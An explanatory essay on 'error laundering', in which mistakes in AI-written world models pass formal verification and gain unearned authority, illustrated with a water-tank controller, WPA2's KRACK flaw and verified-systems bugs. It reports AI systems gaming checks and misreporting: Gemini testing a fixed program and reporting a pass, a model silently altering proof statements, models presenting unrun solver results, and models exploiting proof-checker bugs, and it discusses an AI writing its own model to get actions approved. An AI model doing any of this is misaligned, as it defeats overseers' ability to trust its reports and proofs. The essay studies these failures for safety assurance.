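# Error laundering: how mistakes gain authority when AI writes the models used to verify AI

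## What does a safety proof prove, and who writes the model behind it?

Error laundering occurs when a mistake passes through formal checks that do not test for it and gains the authority of those checks. The problem arises when engineers try to prove that an AI system is safe and let another AI system write the mathematical description of the world that the proof relies on. If that description contains a mistake, the proof's conclusion can be false even if every step is correct.

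Proofs of this kind belong to formal verification, a branch of computer science that engineers apply to operating systems, computer chips and aircraft controllers. It starts from a *formal model*, a description of a system in a mathematical or programming language precise enough for a computer to analyze. Researchers call the model a *world model* when it describes an AI system's environment and is used to predict the effects of the AI system's actions. A *specification* is a formal statement of what must hold, such as "the tank never overflows". A *verifier* is a program that checks whether a system, as described by a formal model, meets a specification. A *proof certificate* is a record of the proof that a small, trusted program can recheck.

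Ammann recounts in *Safeguarded AI* that formally verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter, in a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Ammann directs a British research programme that aims to use AI to extend such results to much larger systems.

### A proof about a tank

Suppose a tank holds 100 units of water. Water flows in at no more than 8 units a minute, and an open drain removes 10 units a minute. At the start of each minute, a controller reads the level and opens the drain for that minute if the level is 90 or more. Otherwise it keeps the drain shut. The drain responds instantly, and the level starts below 90. The specification is that the level never exceeds 100.

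The proof is about a single minute. If the level starts below 90, the drain is shut and at most 8 units arrive, so the level stays below 98. If the level starts at 90 or more but below 98, the drain opens, water leaves faster than it can arrive, and the level falls by at least 2 units. Either way, a level that starts the minute below 98 stays below 98 through the end of it. The first minute starts below 90, so the level stays below 98 in every minute after it too, and overflow is impossible. A thousand days of operation without an overflow would be weaker evidence, because the worst pattern of inflow might not have occurred in that time.

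The number 98 is the part of this argument that someone had to discover. Computer scientists call a statement like "the level is under 98" an invariant, because it holds at the start and every step preserves it. The invariant serves as a proof certificate, since a short program can check the starting level, the two cases and the fact that 98 is less than 100. If 95 replaces 98, the checker rejects the certificate, because a level of 89 with the drain shut can climb to 97. As long as the checker is sound, it doesn't matter who found the invariant or how, so an untrusted AI system can do the search. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) compare the search to finding a needle in a haystack, which is far harder than confirming that one has a needle. They estimate that a checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code.

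A certificate covers the steps from premises to conclusion. The premises include the figures 8 and 10 and the assumption that the drain acts at once, so the proof does not cover a real valve that takes time to open.

### Verification and validation

Engineers have long distinguished verification from validation. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* defines verification as showing that a product complies with each written requirement, and validation as showing that it accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. NASA's *IV&V Services Overview* expresses verification as the question "Are we building the product right?" and validation as "Are we building the right product?"

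The tank proof is purely verification. Validation has to check the two things the proof assumes, the specification and the model. The specification "never overflows" does not capture what the operators want, because a controller that always held the drain open would satisfy it and leave them with an empty tank. The model assumes that the inflow stays within 8 units a minute, and checking that requires a flow meter, not logic. Lecture slides from RWTH Aachen's *Quest for correctness* warn that verification of this sort is "only as good as the model of the system".

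Real attacks support this warning. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the underlying hardware, whose physical properties the proofs had left out. The proofs contained no errors, but they covered only software running on an idealised machine.

NASA advises projects to validate frequently under realistic or simulated conditions, starting in the earliest design phases, while they can still afford to change direction. This assumes that someone can try out the product, which is much harder when the product is a world model of a hospital or a power grid.

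### How an imprecise model can support a valid guarantee

A proof can be useful even though no model is exact. The tank model is very inexact, since the real inflow may follow the weather and the habits of the neighbourhood, and the model includes neither. This doesn't weaken the guarantee. The model permits any inflow from 0 to 8, in any order, including sequences that would never occur in a real tank, and the proof holds for all of them.

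Such a model is a *sound over-approximation*, meaning it allows every behaviour that the real system can show, and possibly more. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) defines an abstract model as sound if every trajectory of the real system has a path in the model that corresponds to it step by step. Any failure that the real system could produce must then also appear in the model, where a verifier can find it, so if all paths in the model are safe, every real trajectory is safe too.

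We can leave out even more detail by dividing the level into three bands: low (below 90), high (from 90 up to 98) and danger (98 and above). If the level is low or high, it will still be in one of those two bands a minute later. It can't go from high to danger because the drain is open and the level falls. This model has three states and no arithmetic, and it cannot predict the level an hour from now to within fifty units, but it is enough to prove that the tank never overflows.

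A model that allows more than the real system can do may produce false alarms. Suppose an engineer who is unsure of the pump allows for an inflow of up to 12. In the model, a tank at 89 with its drain shut can now reach 101, so the verifier reports an overflow that cannot happen in the real tank, whose inflow stays under 8. *Model Checking as Program Verification by Abstract Interpretation (Extended Version)* (2025) describes the same tradeoff, in which a sound analysis catches every counterexample but may also report some that do not exist. False alarms waste the engineer's time, but a model that rules out something real is worse, because it can remove the guarantee without any sign that it has done so.

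Over-approximation can also handle what nobody can predict. The tank model lists the possible inflows without assigning them probabilities, and the system must be safe under all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues propose treating people the same way. They concede that a model of human behaviour that is both readable and accurate may be out of reach, but a world model can specify a set of things a person might do, and the verifier must then check the specification against each. The difficulty is making the set wide enough without making it so wide that almost nothing is provably safe.

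### The guaranteed-safe design

Dalrymple and colleagues generalise from cases like the tank to AI systems as a whole. They object that current practice relies on testing. Testers examined ChatGPT for several months before its release, but users found ways around its precautions within a day. Tests can reveal failures but cannot show that none remain, especially when the world after deployment differs from the test environment or the system detects a test and behaves differently.

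The paper proposes instead that an AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee produced by three components. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and should encode the risks that society is willing to bear, ideally after collective deliberation. A verifier establishes that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. It does this with a proof or, where no proof is available, with a bound on the probability of harm or an estimate that improves with more computation. The definition also sets a very demanding condition, that the world model should cover *all* potential future effects that bear on the specification and over-approximate them where feasible.

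An appendix to the paper restates this in mathematics. A policy π takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Using a set rather than a single distribution allows for uncertainty that nobody can put odds on. A specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and a verifier V computes or estimates that number. The system counts as guaranteed safe if V(π, m) falls within a permissible range. In the tank example, π is the rule about the level of 90, m is the rule for how the level changes, ψ is 1 when overflow is impossible, and the proof shows that ψ is 1.

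A safety proof shows that if the world behaves in one of the ways the world model m allows, the system meets the specification. The guarantee depends on m, so changing m may change the verdict on the same controller.

Dalrymple and colleagues give several replies to the objection that the world is too complicated for any m to be adequate. One is that the calculation can include uncertainty about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, then a policy that provably meets its specification over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If a tank model has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong each minute, the bound is just over 99.8% for a day and about 59% for a year. The formula is correct, but somebody has to supply ε, and many mistakes are not rare. If the drain removes 7 units and the model has 10, the model is wrong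 every time the drain opens.

Another reply is that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would be evidence that accurate models of the world are possible. That is true, but people might not be able to read such a model, and the authors see a possible trade-off between accuracy and readability in models of human behaviour. Their strongest reply seems to be the most general one, that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that may be false, and with a world model those beliefs are at least written down.

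People and AI can each write more or less of a world model. The paper ranks strategies for obtaining one from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded.

| Level | World model | Can a machine write it? | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the system's design | There is nothing to write | None |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box | Yes, through training | None in the definition |
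| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models | Yes | A check that the generator gives enough credence to particular human-made models, for instance from the scientific literature |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models | Yes | A full audit by human experts in the domain |
| 4 | Models of real phenomena that are sound abstractions of the laws of physics | Possibly | A formal verification of that link to physics |
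| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | There is nothing to write | None |

A probabilistic causal model describes which quantities influence which others, and with what probabilities. AI may write the model at Levels 1 to 4, but the audits differ greatly. The Level 2 test works only where people have already written good models for comparison, and an AI could pass it while producing poor models of everything nobody has studied. At Level 3, specialists must read the whole model. At Level 4, a proof connects the model to physics, which removes much of the reliance on the reader's judgement but requires what the paper calls an immense amount of computation. The paper adds that even a perfect physics would leave gaps, since whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physical laws alone do not supply. A single system may mix levels, with a rigorous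 model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it, but a guarantee that depends on both can hardly be firmer than the looser model allows.

Engineers have written adequate world models by hand where they know or control the environment, as with aircraft controllers. The authors doubt that manual work can suffice for systems that deal with human users or whole economies. One of their proposals is to have large language models write the world model as a *probabilistic program*, a computer program that makes random draws as it runs. A program for the tank might draw the day's rainfall, work out the inflow from it and update the level minute by minute. Analysing the program would then give the probability of each outcome. The authors expect the method to scale, since AI does most of the labour, and the result to be readable, especially if the language model learned from code that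 human programmers wrote.

They place such a model at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly someone audits it. So the same program can be at Level 2 or Level 3. The level reflects what people have done to check the program and is a poor guide to its contents. Critics also suspect that this arrangement, in which AI writes the model used to verify AI, is circular.

The main challenge that Dalrymple and colleagues name for this method is predictive accuracy. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026), a research fellow at York, argues that prediction and safety assurance have different aims, which gives a reason to think accuracy should not be the main worry. A model can forecast well from correlations and still leave out the operating limits and causal links on which a safety claim depends. In the tank example, a model that forecasts the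 level to within half a unit on all but the stormiest days, and treats storms as impossible, would predict better than the three-band model, but only the three-band model supports the proof.

### What formal modelling costs

The case for having AI write these models is mostly that it saves labour. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) notes that the work demands specialised expertise. TLA+ is a language that engineers at companies such as Amazon and Microsoft commonly use to model systems of many interacting computers. In *SysMoBench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) estimate that a formal model of a real software system takes an expert "months to years of effort". The model then has to be updated as the software changes.

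Writing a model is slow because the modeller has to decide what goes into it, not because the text is long. Cheng and colleagues use, among other programs, the part of ZooKeeper, a service for coordinating distributed computers, in which the machines elect a leader. That part is 5,360 lines of Java, and an AI-written model of it is 141 lines of TLA+. Even for a spinlock, a simple device that stops two threads of a program from using the same data at once, the modeller has to work out what each function does, add a variable to track where each thread has got to, and decide which operations happen in one indivisible step. The model should leave out details such as debug formatting, but it must keep the indivisible comparison and update of the lock, because the spinlock's safety depends on it. Each omission is a judgement about what can matter, and a model with a wrong omission still looks complete.

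In 2025 Cheng and colleagues found that the best language models handled small systems such as the spinlock well but had limited ability with large ones, such as an implementation of Raft, a protocol by which several computers agree on a shared record. The tools have since advanced. *Specula* (2026) presents a system of AI agents that write specifications of existing code and check them without human involvement. Its developers maintain that careful engineering can make the technique reliable even though the agents are often unreliable. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) describes AI as greatly reducing the effort needed for the proofs themselves.

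In May 2026 Ammann reported that her programme at Britain's publicly funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) had moved £18 million from fine-tuning machine-learning systems into tools that let fleets of AI agents produce formally verified work. She expects that as machines take over the search for proofs, the need for trust will concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people must still understand and audit. The programme is a bet that AI can speed up this work without anyone having to trust it blindly, and Ammann lists how far this is true as an open question.

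A robot or software agent that meets new circumstances every day may need a new world model for each, which raises the demand further. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) call building these models by hand impractical, and had five language models write them from descriptions in ordinary English. They consider separately whether a world model runs without error and whether it represents the situation described, its *faithfulness*.

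## How does a mistake in an AI-written model come to look proven?

Suppose the valve on the tank's drain takes a minute to open, and the AI system writing the model leaves this out. The proof that the level stays below 98 still goes through, because it is a proof about the model. In the real tank, the drain stays shut when the level is just under 90, and the level can then climb to just under 98. The controller then signals the drain to open, but the valve stays shut for another minute, during which 8 more units can arrive. The tank holds only 100 units, so almost 6 can overflow.

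The mistake is easy to correct once someone notices it. If the model included the delay, the verifier would reject the threshold of 90, and the engineer could lower it to 84, which keeps the level below 100 even with the slow valve. But the mistake can get past several checks even when each one works properly.

### From the valve's manual to the decision

The AI system starts from documents. A short description of the plant might read "at 90 the controller opens the drain, which removes 10 units a minute", while the delay appears only in the valve manufacturer's data sheet. No program checks whether a description is complete. Its writer may have known about the delay and thought it too obvious to mention, in which case that knowledge was lost before any AI was involved.

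The AI system then turns the description into code, such as "if the level is 90 or more, subtract 10". A compiler confirms that the code is well formed, and a test run confirms that it doesn't crash. Neither checks the code against a real valve. Djaffal and colleagues found that 134 of 135 AI-written models of games passed a mechanical audit, though only 28 matched the reference model. The code is also more definite than the English sentence, which didn't say when the water starts to flow. A careful reader of that sentence might have asked, but the code gives one answer and doesn't show that there was a choice.

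Sometimes the AI system removes the flaw that the check should have caught. The post *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes asking an early version of Gemini, Google's language model, to write a test for a sorting program with a deliberate bug. Gemini wrote a correct version of the program, ran the test on that version and reported a pass.

The next check, the verifier, is the strongest because it rejects a faulty proof no matter who wrote it. But it cannot catch a mistake in the theorem statement or in the definitions behind it, as *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out. The rule for the drain is one of those definitions. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) identifies the same potential gap in the guaranteed-safe design whenever a language model does the formalization, because a translation from ordinary language is hard to verify independently.

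The omission even makes the verifier's work easier. Attempts to prove a false theorem usually fail, which at least gives people a reason to look again. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project in which AI agents helped formalize statistical learning theory, three misstated claims survived several rounds of the AI's own review. The agent kept leaving gaps in the proofs and proposing to restructure them, until a person constructed counterexamples showing that the claims themselves were wrong. Proving the tank theorem produces no such warning, because the theorem is true of the model.

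The certificate records the invariant, and anyone can recheck it and get the same result. It does not record that the figure of 8 came from a year of meter readings and the drain rule from one sentence in a plant description. Both are now simply premises, with nothing to show which is better supported. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) gives four conditions that must hold for an accepted proof to guarantee the safety of a deployed system, including the soundness of the verifier and the adequacy of whatever ties the model to the real system. Rechecking a certificate gives some protection against an unsound verifier but none against a model that doesn't match the real valve.

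Finally, a plant manager reads "overflow impossible (proven)" and decides to leave the tank unattended at night. The only check at this stage is that a certificate exists, and the claim no longer includes the qualification "in the model". The model may then be reused. If the plant has forty tanks and uses the same drain rule for all of them, all forty proofs leave out the missing minute. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* warns that once people reuse a flawed environment, its error can spread to every system trained in it, every certification based on it and every decision informed by it.

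### What counts as error laundering

Error laundering happens only when the checks run correctly but pass because they don't test for the mistake, and somebody then treats the mistaken premise as better supported than it was before. If the plant manager asks where the drain rule came from and calls the valve's manufacturer, the model contains an error but nobody has laundered it.

The nearest published definition is in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026), which deals with AI agents that call software tools. In this paper, a proposition's *warrant* is the chain of reasoning that links it to observations, and only more observations or better validated rules of inference can strengthen it. Semantic laundering occurs when a proposition with weak warrant passes through a boundary, such as a tool call, and comes out with strong warrant without any added inference.

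A verifier is a harder case than a tool call because it does add inference. The proof gives people an excellent reason to believe that the inflow and drain rules together keep the level under 98, which they had little reason to believe before. But the only evidence that the drain acts at once is still the same single sentence. People launder the error when they extend their confidence in the inference to that premise, which the proof gives them no more reason to believe.

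Error laundering differs from a bug in the verifier, because every correct verifier will accept the tank proof. In July 2026 researchers found a verifier bug in Lean, a widely used proof checker. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem in arithmetic. He had produced it with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a plain contradiction. The developers pushed a fix an hour after his report, and a repaired verifier rejects the disproof. The release notes from Lean (2026) mention that a separate checker did not have this bug, although an attacker could write a proof that exploited both this bug and an unrelated one in that checker.

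In *Automation and Validation*, Cook (2025) considers it far more likely that people are trying to prove the wrong thing than that a faulty AI proof happens to hit an unknown bug in a proof checker. This seems right for accidents, but it is less reassuring if an AI system searches for bugs. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) reports that language models have found bugs in proof checkers and used them to get defective proofs accepted.

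A mistake can also look proven when no check took place. *Know Your Limits* (2026) uses the term "scope laundering" for cases where a language model presents an answer as the output of a logic solver without having run the solver. This happened at rates from 15.3% to 52.5%, depending on the model. A log of which programs ran would expose this, but not the mistake in the tank example.

Error laundering starts with an ordinary modelling error. Every model omits something, and the missing delay could also occur in a spreadsheet. Error laundering differs in what people do with the model after it passes its checks.

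A system exploits a badly written specification when a search or training process finds a loophole, as with the controller that holds the drain open all day so that the tank never overflows. The mistake about the valve delay needs no such process, since the controller would be the same if the model were right. These two kinds of failure can overlap. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes a language model that silently changed proof statements to make them easier to prove. The change was discovered only because the top-level theorem depended on the original statements. Otherwise, a shortcut taken during the proof would have become part of an apparently verified compiler.

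Sabotage can come to look proven in the same way as an accidental mistake. Stanford Law School notes that an adversary may poison the data used to build a world model. Sabotage is harder to catch than an accident because the saboteur can choose an omission that reviewers are unlikely to notice. One commenter on *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any mistakes in them are the commenter's own and "hopefully random".

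### Five kinds of mistake

The tank can illustrate five kinds of mistake, all of which the verifier passes.

| Mistake | What is in the formal text | What happens in the real tank |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted mechanism | No valve delay | The level heads for 106 |
| Wrong constant | The drain removes 10 units a minute; the true figure is 7 | The level creeps up by as much as 1 unit a minute with the drain open |
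| Assumption too strong | The inflow never exceeds 8; a storm brings 12 | The level can go from 89 to 101 in one minute |
| Specification too weak | "The controller orders the drain open whenever it reads 90 or more" | The controller meets the specification while the tank overflows |
| Contradictory assumptions | "The drain opens at once" and "the drain opens a minute after the order" | Anything at all, since the verifier can now prove every statement |

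These mistakes differ in how easily a reader can spot them. A wrong constant or an overconfident assumption appears in a line that someone can compare with a meter, but an omitted mechanism leaves no line to check. In a weak specification every line may be true, so to notice the problem the reader has to remember what the operators originally asked for. Amster and Baker write in *claimcheck* (2026) that a proof of a narrower property than the one requested "is worthless but passes every check". A specification can also pick up errors from the program it is supposed to test. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found that when an AI-written specification accepted an incorrect program, it had usually reproduced the program's error and was less often too loose.

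Contradictory assumptions may come from an AI system that is too diligent. One that reads both the plant description and the data sheet might copy a sentence about the drain from each. Consider the minute just after the controller first orders the drain open. Two lines are enough to prove that the tank is safe:

1. The drain is open during this minute, so either the drain is open during this minute or the tank never overflows.
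2. The drain is not open during this minute, so the tank never overflows.

The first line is valid because a true statement stays true when we add "or" and any other statement to it. The second line eliminates one of the two alternatives, which leaves the other. The argument works equally well if we replace "the tank never overflows" with "the tank overflows every day", so the proof gives no information about the tank.

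A *vacuous proof* is a valid proof that establishes nothing of interest, and one can arise even when the assumptions don't contradict each other. In the original tank model, we can prove that an alarm sounds whenever the level is above 98, even if the plant has no alarm, because the level never goes above 98 in that model. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* gives an example from software, a proof that a translation between two programming languages preserves a program's meaning. If the proof assumes that the program eventually stops, it may be basically useless.

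Engineers can look for contradictions by having the verifier try to derive something false, such as 0 = 1, from the model's assumptions. If it succeeds, the assumptions are contradictory. If it fails, they may be consistent, or the verifier may not have searched far enough. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) supplies machine-checkable certificates of vacuity or unprovability for some of the defective statements it found in test problems for Lean. So a machine can sometimes detect a vacuous statement without any information about its subject. It cannot detect the missing valve delay this way, because a model in which the tank's valve acts instantly is consistent.

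### When people wrote the models

People have made such mistakes without AI. A well-known case concerns WPA2, the security standard for Wi-Fi. When a device joins a network, it and the access point exchange four messages, the "four-way handshake", to agree on a fresh encryption key. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan et al., 2005) gave a formal proof that the protocol was correct, and reported that the proof held for various ways of recovering from failures.

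The handshake had no known weakness for about 14 years, until the KRACK attacks of 2017, which Vanhoef explains in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*. The device installs the key when it receives the third message, and replies with the fourth. If the fourth message gets lost, the access point resends the third, and the device installs the same key again. This resets a counter whose values must never repeat under one key. An attacker who blocks the fourth message can force the reset and then replay or decrypt traffic, and with some encryption methods forge it. Vanhoef reports that every Wi-Fi device was vulnerable to some variant.

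The attack does not contradict the proof, which established that the key stays secret and that both parties are who they claim to be. Both remain true during the attack. According to Vanhoef, the problem is that the proofs did not model when a device should install the key. The standard's original pseudocode described how a device should process certain messages, but not when. Windows and iOS were not vulnerable to the attack on the four-way handshake only because they violated the standard by refusing a repeated third message.

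*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* later presented the first model detailed enough to detect the KRACK attacks. The model covers how ordinary traffic is encrypted and how that encryption interacts with the handshake, and it lets the attacker exploit a repeated counter value. Until then, there was no formal argument that the patches to the core protocol worked.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for failures more systematically in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified research prototypes that keep data consistent across several servers, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the operating system. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. They found no protocol bugs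 in more than eight months of searching, although they found many in unverified systems.

Most of the shim-layer bugs came from assumptions that were too strong. Verdi's code assumed that a single read from the network returns a client's whole request, so a partial request could crash the server. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers used a protocol that can drop or duplicate packets. A client could therefore see a reply to a message and then fail to see the message.

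The specification bugs are more like the tank example. IronFleet's specification did not require each request to take effect only once, though its code did ensure this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch that protection off, and the damaged program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the gap and did not regard it as a bug, since they understood the promised guarantee differently. They then added a comment to the source code to clarify the limit, which had until then been missing from the record other people would rely on. In Chapar, a test was supposed to confirm that a user who can see a post can also see its photo, but it checked the post twice, so it could never fail.

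One of the tool bugs made IronFleet's build tool report success whenever the underlying prover crashed, even for programs that contained a false assertion. This bug did not involve laundering in the sense used here.

Three prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample, as the study acknowledges, but later experience with cryptographic software has been similar. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, describes nine years of HACL\*, a library with 245,000 lines of verified source code, from which code used in Firefox and Linux is generated. Its developers twice found errors in the high-level specifications, and users more commonly found bugs in the surrounding unverified code. Bhargavan also wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code of a newer library, libcrux. In response, Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reported three, two in a mathematical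 specification and one in a correctness proof.

In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) later counted thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine in unverified code and four in verified specifications and proofs. One of the four was a wrong constant and another was a missing step in the mathematics. Kobeissi works for Symbolic Software, which was in an open dispute with libcrux's maintainers, so his wording deserves some caution, though his claim about the constant is easier to check.

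In most of these cases the verified core held up. In *Who Watches the Watchers*, kirancodes had an AI agent test a verified compression program with 105 million runs. The tests found no memory errors in the verified code and one in the Lean software it ran on. That is a strong argument for verification, but it also means the danger is in the specifications, the assumptions about the environment, and the connections to the real world, which are the parts AI writes when it writes the world model.

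### Does a proof make people trust a mistake more?

The name "error laundering" implies that a mistake in an AI-written model comes to look proven, and several experts write as if this were so. Vanhoef remarks that, given the proofs, one would assume the handshake's design is secure. Oechsner, Pereira and Scholl (2025) describe the appeal of formal verification as a proof that humans need not check because a computer has. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes a computer scientist who was convinced he had solved a major mathematical problem because Lean accepted most of his proof. He made bets on it, and the deadline for those bets passed without a finished proof.

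These are anecdotes and impressions. Nobody has shown that the 2005 proof delayed the discovery of KRACK. The handshake's clean record may have been just as reassuring as the proof, and the flaw may have been hard to see. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, asked what value proofs about software deliver to end users, and thought the research literature had not examined some of the questions involved. None of these works reports a direct test, which would give some reviewers a faulty model and others the same model with a valid proof attached, then count how many in each group found the mistake.

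There is also evidence that formality helps people find errors. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* argues that a formalized proof is much more likely to be correct than a long and novel informal argument, and easier to check, even though its definitions may not match the author's intention. In the verified-compiler project, the language model left two steps unproved, and these contained the false assumption that certain variables could never coincide. The gaps were marked in the text, so they had to be revisited. Fonseca and colleagues knew where to look for bugs because verification had confined the risky assumptions to a few hundred lines at the interfaces. Their testing tools, which mainly targeted those lines, detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

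In the most direct experiment, *Algebraic World Model* (2026) gave an AI reviewer, Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5.5, a faulty model of a game, a valid proof that something was impossible under the faulty rules, and access to the game itself. The number of runs that found a counterexample rose to 29 of 42 when the reviewer also received a list of the rules on which the proof depended. This is good evidence that a proof can point a reviewer towards its own weak premises. It is only weak evidence about how much humans trust proofs, and the agent could test its suspicions in the game.

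That last condition probably matters a lot. A list of what the tank proof depends on would include the rule that the drain removes 10 units in any minute that starts at 90 or more. Someone who only reads this rule won't learn about the delay, but someone who times the real drain will notice it on the first attempt. The 2005 WPA2 proof would have been harder to test this way, because its model had no rule about when to install a key.

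## Is it circular to verify AI with a model that AI wrote?

When an AI system writes the model that engineers use to verify an AI system, critics object that the method is circular, because it seems to rely on AI being trustworthy to show that AI is trustworthy. This objection doesn't apply to the models of WPA2 and IronFleet, which people wrote. A sceptic could question those people's skill, but they were not what was being tested.

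### The argument step by step

The objection has four premises:

1. Without a proof, we don't have enough reason to trust the AI system.
2. The proof gives us reason to trust the system only as far as we have reason to believe the model.
3. An AI system wrote the model, and our only reason to believe the model is that we trust its author.
4. We have no more reason to trust the author than to trust the system we want to verify.

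If all four are true, the proof gives us no more reason to trust the system than we had before. An AI system could still write a perfect model of the tank, but we would have no way to tell it from the model that leaves out the valve delay.

Premises 1 and 2 are hard to reject. Nobody would need a safety proof for a system they already trusted, and the proof about the tank is worth little to someone who has no idea whether the drain works as described. The circle is vicious only if premises 3 and 4 also hold, and either can be false. Premise 3 is false for the drain rule if someone times the real drain, because they then have a reason to believe the rule that doesn't depend on who wrote it. Premise 4 is false if the author is more reliable than the system in the respect that matters, for instance because it knows more about valves.

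### Why the proof can come from anyone

The objection is much less damaging because it applies only to the model, not to the proof. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a proof is a long series of small steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by one of a fixed set of rules. A small part of the program, the *kernel*, checks the steps. As with the tank's certificate, it doesn't matter where the steps came from, so we can believe a proof even if its author was guessing or trying to deceive us.

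The same idea appears in an early plan by Dalrymple (known online as davidad), *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He wanted capable AI to help with the checking in a way that could change how long it took but never whether the answer was correct. He has since described the draft as largely outdated, but this part survives in the British programme he went on to direct. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he added that a trusted kernel gives AI systems feedback that is much harder to cheat than ordinary software tests, because a proof has to cover all cases.

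The kernel can have bugs, as Lean's did in 2026. But engineers can use the same kernel for a tank and for a power grid, so their work examining it benefits every later proof. They can also recheck a proof with a separately written kernel.

No kernel can do this for the model, because logic alone can't determine whether a drain takes a minute to open. An engineer could derive the drain rule from a more detailed model of the valve, but that model would have premises of its own, and eventually someone has to take a measurement. Logic alone can't determine whether the specification is right either, because that depends on what the operators want.

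People can easily take a valid proof as evidence that the formal statement says what was intended. Dalrymple and colleagues outline a way to train an AI system to translate mathematics into formal language. One language model translates statements from the literature, and another tries to prove them. If the proof succeeds, and the formal statement helps to prove other results just as the original did, the translation counts as correct and becomes training data. Without the condition about other results, this process would launder errors, since a translation that leaves out a difficulty is often easier to prove. The condition is a safeguard in mathematics because a mistranslated theorem probably won't help to prove the results that the original does. A model of a hospital has no such network of related theorems, so a similar training loop would need to check it against measurements instead.

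### Four possible authors

Suppose first that the AI system controlling the tank also wrote the tank model. It doesn't know about the slow valve, so it opens the drain at 90 and writes a model in which the drain acts at once. The proof succeeds because the controller and the model share the same misunderstanding. The verifier can still catch some mistakes. If the system had miscalculated and chosen 95, the verifier would have rejected the controller. But the proof shows only that the controller is safe if the system's beliefs about the tank are true. The circularity doesn't undermine the check on the system's reasoning, but it leaves those beliefs unchecked. This is worse if the system is trying to get a particular action approved, because it can write the model to suit that action.

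Another AI from the same model family is a somewhat better author than the controller itself. It hasn't seen the controller's earlier work, so it won't repeat a misreading that happened once by chance. But if both systems learned from texts that describe drains opening without mentioning the delay, both will probably leave it out. The check is still viciously circular wherever the two share a gap, and an outsider can't easily see where that is. Two systems with the same training may also have the same unwanted aims, in which case the second AI could favour the controller without any communication between them.

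A weaker AI is less able to plan a subtle deception, so premise 4 fails for it as far as motives are concerned. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using a narrow system to write proofs. It would work only with a theorem prover and be trained only on mathematics and computer science, so it would know little about the outside world. This safeguard isn't available for an AI that writes world models, because modelling a hospital, unlike finding a proof, requires that knowledge.

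When a weak AI writes the model, the main danger is that it makes ordinary mistakes, which a stronger controller could exploit. A search for a policy that passes the proof may turn up policies that pass only because the model has a gap. A commenter on davidad's post describes this as "putting adversarial pressure on your theorem". In the commenter's summary, the plan treats the model as a large set of models, which people build with enormous effort, and requires the policy to be safe under every one. A policy that exploits a gap in one model should then fail in another, as long as the set contains something close to reality.

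Finally, a person may write the model with suggestions from an AI. An engineer who knows the valve and takes only the notation from the AI avoids the circularity. If the engineer accepts the AI's drain rule without checking it, the problem is the same as in one of the earlier cases, even though a person signed the model. In davidad's plan, AI systems would generate most of the model, and human work would be reduced to something like code review. He was hopeful about this partly because, by his account, at least three people have reviewed each of Google's several billion lines of code. He also raised the objection that people judge formal statements badly, even ones of only a few hundred lines, and he warned that reading a language model's output is no substitute for understanding the formal text. Anyone who relies on an AI's summary of an AI-written model is again trusting the author.

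Some advocates of the guaranteed-safe design therefore oppose fully automating world modelling. They accept AI assistants for human experts, but they fear that if AI did all the work, the world model would contain honest mistakes and the effects of *misalignment*, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend.

### Deliberate errors and Thompson's compiler

The worry about relying on a tool to check itself is older than modern AI. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, discussed it in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler translates code that people can read into instructions that a machine can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so each version compiles the next. Thompson described an altered compiler that adds a back door whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, and adds the same alteration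 whenever it compiles a new compiler. The alteration then no longer has to appear in any source code, so someone could read every line of the compiler and the password program, find nothing wrong, and still end up with the back door.

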